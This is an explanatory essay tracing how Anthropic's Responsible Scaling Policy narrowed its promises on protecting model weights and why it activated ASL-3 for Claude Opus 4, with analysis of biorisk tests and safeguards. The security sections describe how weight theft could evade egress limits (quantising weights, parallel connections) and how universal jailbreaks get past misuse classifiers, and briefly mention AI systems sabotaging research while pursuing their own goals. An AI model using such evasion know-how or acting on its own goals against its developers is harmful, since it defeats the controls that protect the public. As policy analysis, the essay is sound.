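# Anthropic's security commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy and the activation of ASL-3 in May 2025

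## What did Anthropic promise about protecting model weights, and how did the promise change before May 2025?

Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models, has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that ties the training and release of more capable models to how well it can protect them from theft and misuse. The first version took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic revised the policy three times before 22 May 2025, when it first applied the policy's third safety level, ASL-3, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Two of those revisions changed which kinds of attackers Anthropic promised to prevent from stealing its models.

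A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone who steals them and has the hardware to run them can use the model. Most of a released model's safeguards depend on the developer's own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. These include programs that screen requests and answers, logs, and the power to close an account or patch a weakness. A stolen copy does keep its training to refuse harmful requests, but in version 1.0 of the policy Anthropic (2023) wrote that such training "can almost certainly be fine-tuned away" (fine-tuning is a short further round of training) for under 1% of the cost of training the model.

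From the start, Anthropic's policy separated deployment risks from containment risks. Deployment risks come from people using a model that the company runs. Containment risks come from "merely possessing a powerful AI model", and theft is the main example. The policy concerns only catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition includes only events that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

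An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered set of safeguards, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous biological materials. Each level covers both deployment and security. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models became too capable for the safeguards it had in place.

### Version 1.0: hard for criminals, expensive for states

In September 2023, Anthropic's current model was Claude 2, which it placed at ASL-2. It did not think possessing such a model carried a significant risk of catastrophe, and it promised to defend the weights and code of ASL-2 models against opportunistic attackers. The measures were mostly what one would expect of any careful technology firm: supplier reviews, visitor logs, security training, role-based access, encrypted disks, and bounties for reporting flaws.

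Anthropic reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that passed at least half of a set of tests for autonomous replication. It promised that before training such a model, it would have security good enough that non-state attackers would probably fail to steal the weights, and that advanced attackers such as states could not steal them "without significant expense". It reasoned that a stolen ASL-3 model in the hands of a malicious or careless actor would create a significant risk of catastrophic misuse, and a small additional risk that the model could survive and spread on its own after someone improved it.

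Against states, then, Anthropic promised only to make theft expensive. It put no figure on "significant expense", and it is hard to see how anyone could have checked whether the company had met that standard. Still, the promise did cover states, and Anthropic repeated it in the appendix as "some defense against state-level attackers".

A footnote narrowed the other half of the promise. By non-state attackers Anthropic meant hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies. It left out about ten groups with state-level resources or backing and deferred them, along with states, to higher levels. This exclusion was in the first version of the policy as well as later ones. Those ten groups arguably still came under the weaker promise as "advanced threat actors", but Anthropic did not say whether they did.

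The appendix held the controls. Anthropic drew them from a forthcoming report on securing model weights by Sella Nevo of RAND, an American research institute, Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs, and others, and it developed the ASL-3 measures in consultation with them. At ASL-3 the company committed itself to:

- centralised, restricted storage for sensitive weights, which staff would reach through managed interfaces rather than by direct download;
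- multi-party controls, so that no single employee could act alone;
- a strict inventory of all software used in development, with cryptographic signatures at deployment, and staff computers that run only allowed programs;
- physical sweeps of the premises, decoy systems to expose intruders, and limits on the number of queries for each set of credentials;
- a dedicated team of in-house attackers, with continuing access to design and code, whose work would include testing for insider threats.

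Judging by the controls above, ASL-3 appears to have covered theft by a single disloyal engineer. Defence against a state with many accomplices inside the company was left to ASL-4. In Anthropic's early sketch of that level, theft should be prohibitively costly for a state even with the help of "a significant number of employees".

### Version 2.0: outcomes in place of controls

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy a year later. The cover of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives only a date, 15 October 2024, but the next version's changelog labels it 2.0. From then on, "ASL" referred only to a set of safeguards, whereas people had previously also spoken of "ASL-3 models". This mostly tidied up the terminology, since Anthropic had already noted in 2023 that it meant the term primarily for safety measures. A higher level is now required when a model reaches a Capability Threshold, a level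 of dangerous ability that Anthropic specifies in advance.

Anthropic had to apply the ASL-3 Security Standard to any model that reached either of two capability thresholds. The first, which Anthropic later named CBRN-3, covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models that reached this threshold also required the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, a set of protections against misuse by a released model's users. The second threshold covered models that could automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI development.

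Under version 1.0, early signs of autonomous replication were enough to trigger ASL-3 containment. Anthropic removed that trigger and instead made similar abilities a "checkpoint", by which it aimed "to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 Security Standard. This was a much weaker commitment than making the standard a condition for training. Anthropic explained that it no longer believed abilities at that level made the standard necessary.

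The security standard now required an outcome. Anthropic would have to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example "through novel attack chains or insider compromise", or the ten or so state-backed groups, which Anthropic now described as able to build new attacks on 0-day flaws (software flaws that the defender does not yet know about).

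Anthropic's changelog said this change "clarified" its threat models. That is fair for criminals and untargeted state hacking, and it is easier to hold a company to a list of named attackers than to "significant expense". But the change removed Anthropic's only promise to protect its weights from states that target it specifically. Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. This makes sense for CBRN-3, since a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that is dangerous because it helps beginners. It makes much less sense for a model that speeds up AI research, which a rival state would very much want, though Anthropic did say it expected such a model to need a higher security standard that would hold against states.

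To show that it met the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic set itself four criteria:

- **Threat modelling:** a map of who might attack which assets and how, following established practice, with plans for revising it.
- **Security frameworks:** controls in line with industry standards, covering access, the software and hardware supply chain, monitoring and resources. Anthropic expected this to take roughly 5–10% of its employees.
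- **Audits:** plans for independent validation, sample checks of whether controls work, and periodic tests by recognised expert attackers.
- **Third-party environments:** documentation of how models meet the same criteria on a partner's systems.

The new version replaced much of the old appendix's "must" with "we expect this will include". The RAND report had been the basis of the controls. Now published, it became one of several guides to follow "where appropriate". Anthropic explained that it wanted to adapt its safeguards as its understanding improved. One reader commented on Anthropic's LessWrong forum post announcing the new version, complaining that "practically nothing is predefined". The reader withdrew part of this after another pointed out that version 1.0 had not fixed its evaluations in advance either. The complaint seems right about the security controls, and Anthropic more or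 less agreed, calling the new requirements "less prescriptive".

In 2023, Anthropic also promised to publish a fuller list of its implemented security measures once the RAND report was out. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post comparing the two versions, RAND published the report in late May 2024 and Anthropic never published the list.

The closest equivalent is a description of planned ASL-3 safeguards published on 15 October 2024, the same day as version 2.0. Anthropic (2026) still keeps it on its page of policy updates and calls it non-binding. The security section lists seventeen controls and is in places more specific than the old appendix. For instance, Anthropic planned to replace persistent high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access, which would require a hardware key, a stated justification and another employee's approval each time. It also planned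 to set out fake model weights as bait. Anthropic added that many of the measures were already in place but did not say which.

### Version 2.1: no advance definition of the next level

The revision of 31 March 2025 left the list of attackers alone. In version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) the company added a higher weapons threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, and split the AI research threshold into two. It also dropped a promise from 2023: to define the tests for each level before training a model that belonged to the level below. Capability Thresholds do not come in neat groups, Anthropic argued, so it would reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. (Version 2.0 had already loosened the timing, from before training to before deployment.)

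*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) brought the change to wider notice on the day Claude Opus 4 came out. A spokesperson told Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later added that it did define thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied, correctly, that the original promise had also covered detailed warning-sign evaluations. The "quietly" in his title is partly accurate, since the summary on Anthropic's update page mentions only the new commitment and not the one it replaced, but the changelog inside version 2.1 states the decision plainly.

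Protection against states now belonged to the ASL-4 Security Standard, which Anthropic had described only as one that would protect against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic had therefore moved its 2023 promise to make theft expensive for states into a standard whose details it had not published.

### Version 2.2: the insider exclusion

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, narrowing its promise about insider threats. It had previously promised to mitigate "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2 of the policy (2025), it promised to mitigate "basic insider risk" and excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders.

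An insider counts as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. All other insiders are basic. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, but read with the footnote, this means only basic insiders. The temporary access that Anthropic had planned in October 2024 does not bring anyone back into scope, because employees who can request it still count as sophisticated.

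The commitment changed little for state-compromised insiders, because version 2.0 had already excluded state programmes that work through "insider compromise". But in October 2024 the commitment had also covered employees acting for themselves, a criminal group or a competitor, and the revised one did not.

| Attacker | 2023 (version 1.0) | 2024 (version 2.0) | 2025 (version 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
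| Criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing | Excluded from "non-state attackers" | Out | Out |
| States using broad, untargeted techniques | Theft must cost "significant expense" | In scope | In scope |
| States that specifically target Anthropic | Theft must cost "significant expense" | Out | Out |
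| Employees with no access to systems that process weights | No exclusion | In scope | In scope |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | No exclusion | In scope, unless highly sophisticated and state-compromised | Out |

*ASL-3 security only. The 2024 column also holds for version 2.1.*

The day after the activation, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" to meet requirements "isn't how safety policies are supposed to work". Lovely, in the comments under his own article, called this a more significant walkback than the one he had reported. The dates support Greenblatt's claim about the timing. His claim about the motive is a natural inference, but Anthropic justified the change with threat models and did not say whether it could have met the older wording. On its update page,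 Anthropic calls version 2.2 "a minor revision". Whether it was minor depends largely on which systems process weights and how many people can request access to them, and Anthropic published neither. Anthropic did not need consent from anyone outside the company, since under the policy the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold it to account.

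A later dispute concerned the word "insider", which Anthropic did not fully define. Its models also run on cloud companies' machines, and those companies' staff may be able to access the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, another forum post, argues that "insiders" means people who work at Anthropic, and that applying the word to employees of Amazon or Google would be a big stretch. If so, the exclusion does not cover cloud staff, and Anthropic must protect the weights against them. The wider reading would exclude many people whom Anthropic neither hires nor supervises. The narrow reading seems to me the natural one for a footnote attached to the words "internal employees".

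Anthropic gave a reason for each threshold that requires ASL-3 security. For CBRN-3, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of users having access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests) than through theft. It concluded that the relatively few employees who might be capable of theft do not significantly affect the risk.

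This is plausible as a claim about likelihood, since people try to jailbreak released models all the time and don't need a job at Anthropic to do it. But a thief can publish stolen weights and give large numbers of users an unguarded model, which is the outcome Anthropic says it is worried about. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, and its Deployment Standard requires it to do so promptly, but it cannot recall a stolen copy. In 2023 it said that one malicious or careless actor with a stolen ASL-3 model would be enough to create a significant risk of catastrophe. Version 2.2 of its policy kept a footnote conceding that a model may be unable to pass the misuse tests if its weights are released, because fine-tuning strips the safeguards so easily. By Anthropic's own description, then, theft is rarer than jailbreaking but worse. The stronger part of the argument is that the small number of possible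 thieves makes an attempt less likely, but those people also have the most direct access to the weights.

The second reason concerns AI R&D-4, the threshold for models that can do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic wrote that the threat models here "generally do not depend on model weight theft" and instead involve AI systems that carry out sabotage inside the company. That may be true, but the only ASL standard Anthropic requires at AI R&D-4 is the Security Standard, which is meant to prevent weight theft. For sabotage, it requires a separate written case that it has dealt with the risks of models pursuing their own goals. This reason for leaving out insiders is hard to reconcile with requiring protection against outside thieves at the same threshold, because it assumes that theft hardly matters there.

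## Why did Anthropic apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without knowing that the model required it?

Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it could no longer show that its best model, Claude Opus 4, was well below CBRN-3, the lower of its two weapons thresholds. It had not established that the model was over the threshold, and it called the step a precaution. But under its policy, failing to show that a model is well below a threshold has the same consequence as the model crossing it.

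### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under ASL-2 because it judged the model far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold. But it saw some improvement on stand-in tasks for making biological weapons and expected future models to approach or cross the threshold soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to prepare stronger protections for its next frontier model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to have to refine them in use.

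Anthropic tested Opus 4 at several stages of training. Some versions were "helpful-only", meaning they had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. One team reported on the model's abilities, using the scores of all the versions, and another team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy inside the company, then made the decision. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2.

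### What the tests found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models gives the results, nearly all of them on biology. The public case for ASL-3 therefore rests on biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also covers chemical, nuclear and radiological ones. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. It left nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration and does not publish those results.

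The most direct evidence came from a planning trial. Anthropic hired groups of 8–10 people through two outside firms and gave them up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for people using Sonnet 4, and 63% for people using Opus 4. Anthropic calculated each model's "uplift" by dividing its score by the control score, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 1.53 on the same rubric. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

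In its threat analysis, Anthropic had treated an uplift of 2.8 or less as acceptable risk and an uplift of 5 or more as significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the ASL-3 threshold to rule ASL-3 out. This was sensible given the size of the trial. The averages for Opus 4 and the control group each had a margin of 13 percentage points, and the Opus 4 group would have passed 2.8 by scoring just over 70% instead of 63%.

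The upper level is harder to make sense of. A few weeks later, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research organisation Epoch AI looked at the biological tests of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). They wrote that they could not tell where Anthropic's levels came from, and noticed that the upper level, five times the control score, would be 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached that level in this trial, however much it helped.

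Anthropic also ran proxy tests, which measure skills related to weapons work without anyone doing that work. The table shows the planning trial and the proxy tests with the clearest pass marks.

| Test | Level Anthropic set | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules ASL-3 out, over 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
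| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | At least expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

*The virology task scores allow a model five attempts.*

On the first virology task, Opus 4 scored above the level Anthropic had set for ruling ASL-3 in. This is the strongest published sign that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic wrote only that the results on the two tasks increased its concern. It may not have drawn a stronger conclusion because the model's score on the second task was below the same level, though it did not give that reason.

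Other tests were less alarming or told Anthropic little. On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 18, and Anthropic considered the human marking unreliable. No model completed a test of whether it could get a dangerous design past DNA suppliers' screening. All the models beat the experts on the virology questions with images, but so had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the test no longer helped distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

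Anthropic also relied on expert judgement. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the models over three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Deloitte found that Sonnet 4 performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had not improved enough to increase harm. Both new models still made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

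Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2 mainly because of that judgement and its low uplift in the planning trial. But its scores on both virology tasks fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation, and the planning trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect the result to change.

Ho and Berg concluded that tests like these do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Written plans and multiple-choice questions cannot measure laboratory skill or access to equipment. But Ho and Berg could not rule the danger out either, so they thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. They also warned that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, and that outsiders must take most of the results on trust. Anthropic did well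 in their comparison, with ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 against four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models.

### Was the step voluntary or required?

Weak evidence in both directions led to ASL-3 because Anthropic had placed the burden of proof on itself. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company may keep a model at ASL-2 only if it can show that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold, even after the improvements that outsiders could be expected to make to it. To do so, it needs:

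- a convincing map of the most likely and most harmful ways to misuse the model, with no substantial risk left out;
- tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills;
- a demonstration that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get useful enough results from the model, even with its safety training removed;
- informal forecasts of how much the results might improve before the next full round of testing.

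If Anthropic cannot show this, it "will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It must then apply ASL-3 and check that the model does not need ASL-4. Anthropic did this check for Opus 4 and found the model still far from CBRN-4, the higher weapons threshold. The other threshold that requires ASL-3 security, AI R&D-4, did not affect the decision. All the Anthropic researchers surveyed agreed that Opus 4 could not do an entry-level colleague's job on its own.

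Anthropic's wording on the day of release does not fully match this rule. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had decided "proactively" to use ASL-3 and that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". But it also wrote that it is "required to implement" a higher standard whenever it has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. The system card lists the ASL-3 safeguards as "required" for Opus 4, while its introduction calls them "precautionary" and "provisional".

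Much of the confusion arises because "required" can mean either that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need ASL-3 or that the policy obliged Anthropic to apply it. Anthropic left open whether the model needed ASL-3, but the policy obliged the company to apply it once the company had said that it could not rule out the need. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one that it treated as if it had. Anthropic must apply the same safeguards in both cases.

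A footnote to the policy offers Anthropic some support. It describes a period in which the company cannot rule out the risk "to our satisfaction" and so will "choose to implement" the safeguards, which does sound voluntary. But the main text uses "will", and Anthropic's real choice is in judging whether its evidence is good enough. Once it judges that the evidence falls short, the policy does not allow it to release the model under ASL-2.

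So Anthropic chose to start building ASL-3 protections after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the policy required it to apply them when it released Opus 4. To comply, the company had to meet the whole standard, including the promise about insiders that it had narrowed eight days earlier. If ASL-3 had been optional, Anthropic could have met only part of the standard and still kept its word.

Anthropic also left open a return to ASL-2, writing in the announcement that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had "not surpassed" the threshold. That condition is easier to meet than the policy's, which requires the model to be "sufficiently below" the threshold. A model just under CBRN-3 would meet the announcement's condition but arguably not the policy's.

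Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that when the company is unsure whether it can rule out the risk of helping a novice terrorist, "we want to bias towards caution" (Billy Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He added, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", but said it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". This closely matches the policy's rule, although "want" again makes an obligation sound like a preference.

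Kaplan told Perrigo that someone could try to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible". The published tests don't show that it is possible, since every participant in the planning trial hit critical failures and nobody did any laboratory work. He may have been referring to the probabilistic model that Anthropic uses to turn test results into estimates of real-world risk. The system card mentions this model but doesn't give its results.

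He also gave a commercial reason for preparing early. "We really don't want to impact customers," he told Perrigo earlier that May, while Anthropic was finishing the safeguards. If Anthropic had waited for proof that the model required ASL-3 before starting work on it, the company might have had a finished model that it could not sell.

### What did Anthropic determine later?

Anthropic kept ASL-3 for its later leading models. The *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum*, published when Anthropic updated Opus 4 in August 2025, divided the biological tests into those meant to rule out ASL-4 and "additional" automated tests for ASL-3. By then, ruling out ASL-4 seems to have become the main task. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 in February 2026. In his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this classification but argued that Anthropic's process for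 reaching it was "breaking down".

That same month, when it published version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but Anthropic was still substantially uncertain whether they had passed it. It gave biological risk as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high.

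Nine months later, Anthropic still could not reliably answer the question it had left open about Opus 4 in May 2025. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, and it admitted that its uncertainty made its case weak. But "cannot rule out" worked as a rule for deciding when to add safeguards, because Anthropic did not have to resolve the scientific question first.

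CB-1, the threshold that succeeded CBRN-3 for known chemical and biological weapons, also concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", though it held its judgement on chemical and biological risks "with some uncertainty". Anthropic had declined to make such a finding about Opus 4.

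Anthropic still uses the more cautious wording for other recent models. On its page of model summaries, Anthropic (2026) writes that it "treats" Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gives them matching safeguards. This classification has become routine. In 2025 it took a planning trial and three days of expert questioning, but Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, for these risks with automated tests alone. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic released the two models in November 2026 and said Fable 5.2's biology safeguards were as robust as its predecessor's.

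Anthropic has since faced similar uncertainty about CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic changed the threshold from models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the same risk report as the change, Anthropic stated that its models may give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording and the burden of proof it applied to Opus 4, Anthropic would have struggled to rule out CB-2.

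## What protections did ASL-3 bring, and can outsiders tell whether they met the standard?

Under ASL-3, Anthropic added controls on access to its model weights and filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. It has described both in some detail. But no outside body has publicly confirmed that the access controls made the company "highly protected" against the attackers the standard covers, and Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to judge this for themselves.

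### Six routes to the weights

In its report on the activation, Anthropic listed six routes a thief might use to steal model weights. Four are ways of getting in, and the other two are steps the intruder then has to take: gaining wider access (privilege escalation) and copying the weights out (exfiltration).

| Route | Examples | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Employee devices | Malware, phishing, stolen laptops | Allowlisting of software |
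| Supply chain | Tampered software libraries or development tools | Reviewed and signed code changes |
| Physical attacks | Office break-ins, hidden surveillance devices, coercion of staff | Office security and guest management |
| Cloud systems | Exposed servers, wrongly configured services | Separated networks, security review of changes |
| Privilege escalation | An account with limited access reaches the weights | Two-party approval |
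| Exfiltration | Copying data out over the network | Egress bandwidth control |

*Anthropic itself matched allowlisting, code review and egress control to these routes. The other pairings follow from its descriptions.*

Anthropic wrote that it had added more than 100 new controls, and it highlighted four. In its announcement that day, it used the same figure for all the controls in its approach, so it is unclear how many were new.

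Allowlisting lets staff computers run only programs that Anthropic has approved, so malware that an employee downloads by mistake won't start, even if no antivirus company has seen it before. Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting and its detection software block "less sophisticated malware". Allowlisting doesn't stop an intruder who steals a password or misuses an approved program, because that intruder doesn't need to install anything.

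The code controls apply to the repositories that hold model weights and security systems. Some changes need extra reviews, and a named team is responsible for each critical part. Every change must carry a cryptographic signature, which proves whose key signed it but not that the change is safe. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. For software from outside the company, Anthropic relies on scanning and verifying the packages.

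Under two-party approval, an employee can get access to the weights only with a second person's permission, which expires automatically. A thief who takes over one account therefore still has to deceive or recruit someone else. The rule also restrains employees with access to the weights, although Anthropic had just excluded them from the threats the standard covers. It probably helps less if an intruder takes over a server that runs Claude, because such servers have to read the weights without a person approving each use.

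Most of this follows the plans Anthropic published in October 2024, which included allowlisting, multi-party approval and decoys, but not egress limits. Anthropic had also planned to sweep its offices for surveillance devices and to have an Executive Risk Council oversee security. The 2025 report mentions neither, but it describes only some of Anthropic's controls, so the company may have introduced them anyway.

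### How much time does the egress limit buy?

Egress bandwidth control limits how fast data can leave the computing environment that holds the weights. A large model's weights contain so much data that sending them over a slow connection takes a long time. Anthropic called this the more experimental of its measures.

The minimum time needed to steal a model's weights is their size divided by the speed limit on outgoing data. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so transferring it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds. The examples below are illustrative because Anthropic doesn't publish the exact sizes of its models or its speed limits.

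| Size of weights | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 3 terabytes | 6.7 hours | 27.8 days |

The larger size may be more realistic for recent models, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the weights as "multi-terabyte".

The delay gives Anthropic time to notice the theft and cut the connection, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well Anthropic monitors its data transfers. Nine days is long enough for security staff to investigate a steady, unexplained flow of data, whereas a thief who needed only two hours could finish overnight.

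A thief can also shorten the transfer by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. This makes the file a quarter of the size and cuts the transfer from nine days to a little over two, though it usually makes the model somewhat worse. Using several connections at once would also save time, unless the limit covers their combined traffic. The limit doesn't stop someone who carries out a disk, copies the weights from a partner's system that has no such limit, or uses the model without copying it.

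In May 2025 Anthropic described its egress controls, which limit the flow of data out of its systems, as "preliminary". It expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to steal the model weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low. The more immediate benefit of setting limits was that Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems. It also saw the work as preparation for possibly moving the weights to networks with no outside connection.

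### Filters against misuse

The main deployment measure is Constitutional Classifiers, a set of language models that read requests and answers and block harmful content in real time. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" of prohibited, borderline and acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. At first they covered only biological weapons. The main targets are what Anthropic calls "highly effective" universal jailbreaks in a companion report on these safeguards, meaning those that still get detailed, accurate answers from the model. Anthropic reasoned that making a weapon requires help over a long period, so a jailbreak that works only once matters much less. It also used slower classifiers to look for jailbreaks afterwards, hired firms to search for them online, and paid bounties to people who reported them. Vetted users could get exemptions from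 the filters.

By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since the launch. It had expected one to be publicly available on 10–20% of days or fewer. More than 100 people a month took part in the bounty programme, which paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. They and other testers did find jailbreaks privately. Most of these seemed to make the model less capable, but Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped. Human testers may also miss many jailbreaks, so a bounty programme that finds few is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated attack system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons with that year's bounties, across eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

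### Did the security meet Anthropic's own criteria?

Under version 2.2 of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards met the standard. Anthropic's activation report does not explain how they reached that decision. In it, Anthropic wrote that it believed its deployment measures made it "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, as the Deployment Standard requires. It did not state that its security measures made it "highly protected", although activating the standard implied this.

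The policy set four criteria for showing that security was good enough. Anthropic can fairly claim to have met the first, threat modelling, because it mapped the attackers, assets and attack routes and had outside partners check the work.

The second criterion, security frameworks, includes staffing. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security, and reported 5.2% in "security and security-adjacent roles", just above the bottom of that range. Anthropic did not explain which jobs counted as security-adjacent, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

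Anthropic also cited four certifications: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and CSA STAR Level 2. These required independent audits, so they are evidence that the company manages security in an orderly way. But they are general certifications and don't establish whether a skilled criminal group could steal a model. Anthropic's ASL-2 standard already mentioned SOC 2 compliance, so that certification is weak evidence that the company had reached ASL-3.

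The policy's third criterion, audits, required only plans, so Anthropic could comply before anyone had tested whether the new controls worked. Anthropic went somewhat further, as outside auditors had already examined its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions" for improving it. But it didn't name the auditors or publish their findings. It also didn't publish results from the kind of audit that would matter most here, which tests whether a sample of controls works in practice.

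The fourth criterion covers third-party environments, such as the cloud services that run Claude. Anthropic wrote that partners must have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review, protection against insiders and penetration testing (simulated attacks by hired experts). It published no evidence that any partner meets these requirements.

Critics have focused on these partners. The forum post that reads "insiders" as Anthropic's own employees concluded that the company was probably breaking its commitments. An Anthropic employee who defended the company in a forum discussion thought the standard covered attacks by partner staff who can physically reach the machines but aren't authorised to access the weights. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but wrote that this "isn't my call" and did not know all the details of how Anthropic had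 vetted its partners' controls. These comments are some evidence of what people inside the company believed, but they don't settle the dispute.

Anthropic also listed next steps, beginning with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Any large company has some exceptions, and the standard does not require perfect security. But one exception may be enough for a thief, and Anthropic did not disclose how many there were or whether any affected the weights.

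Anthropic probably met the written criteria, partly because those criteria cover plans and documentation as well as working controls. It is much harder to judge whether Anthropic achieved the outcome the criteria were supposed to demonstrate. That would take evidence such as the results of realistic attacks by outside experts, including what they tried and how far they got.

### What has come out since the activation?

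When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it argued that ASL-3 as a whole had proved feasible and that it had been improving the safeguards ever since. Its Risk Report from the same month lists ten notable security controls. Some are more specific versions of measures from 2025, such as requiring privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour and blocking the use of stolen credentials for sensitive operations from outside approved networks. Anthropic believed it would be "difficult" for most attackers, excluding sophisticated insiders and those with state backing, to steal the weights, but it published no test results to support this.

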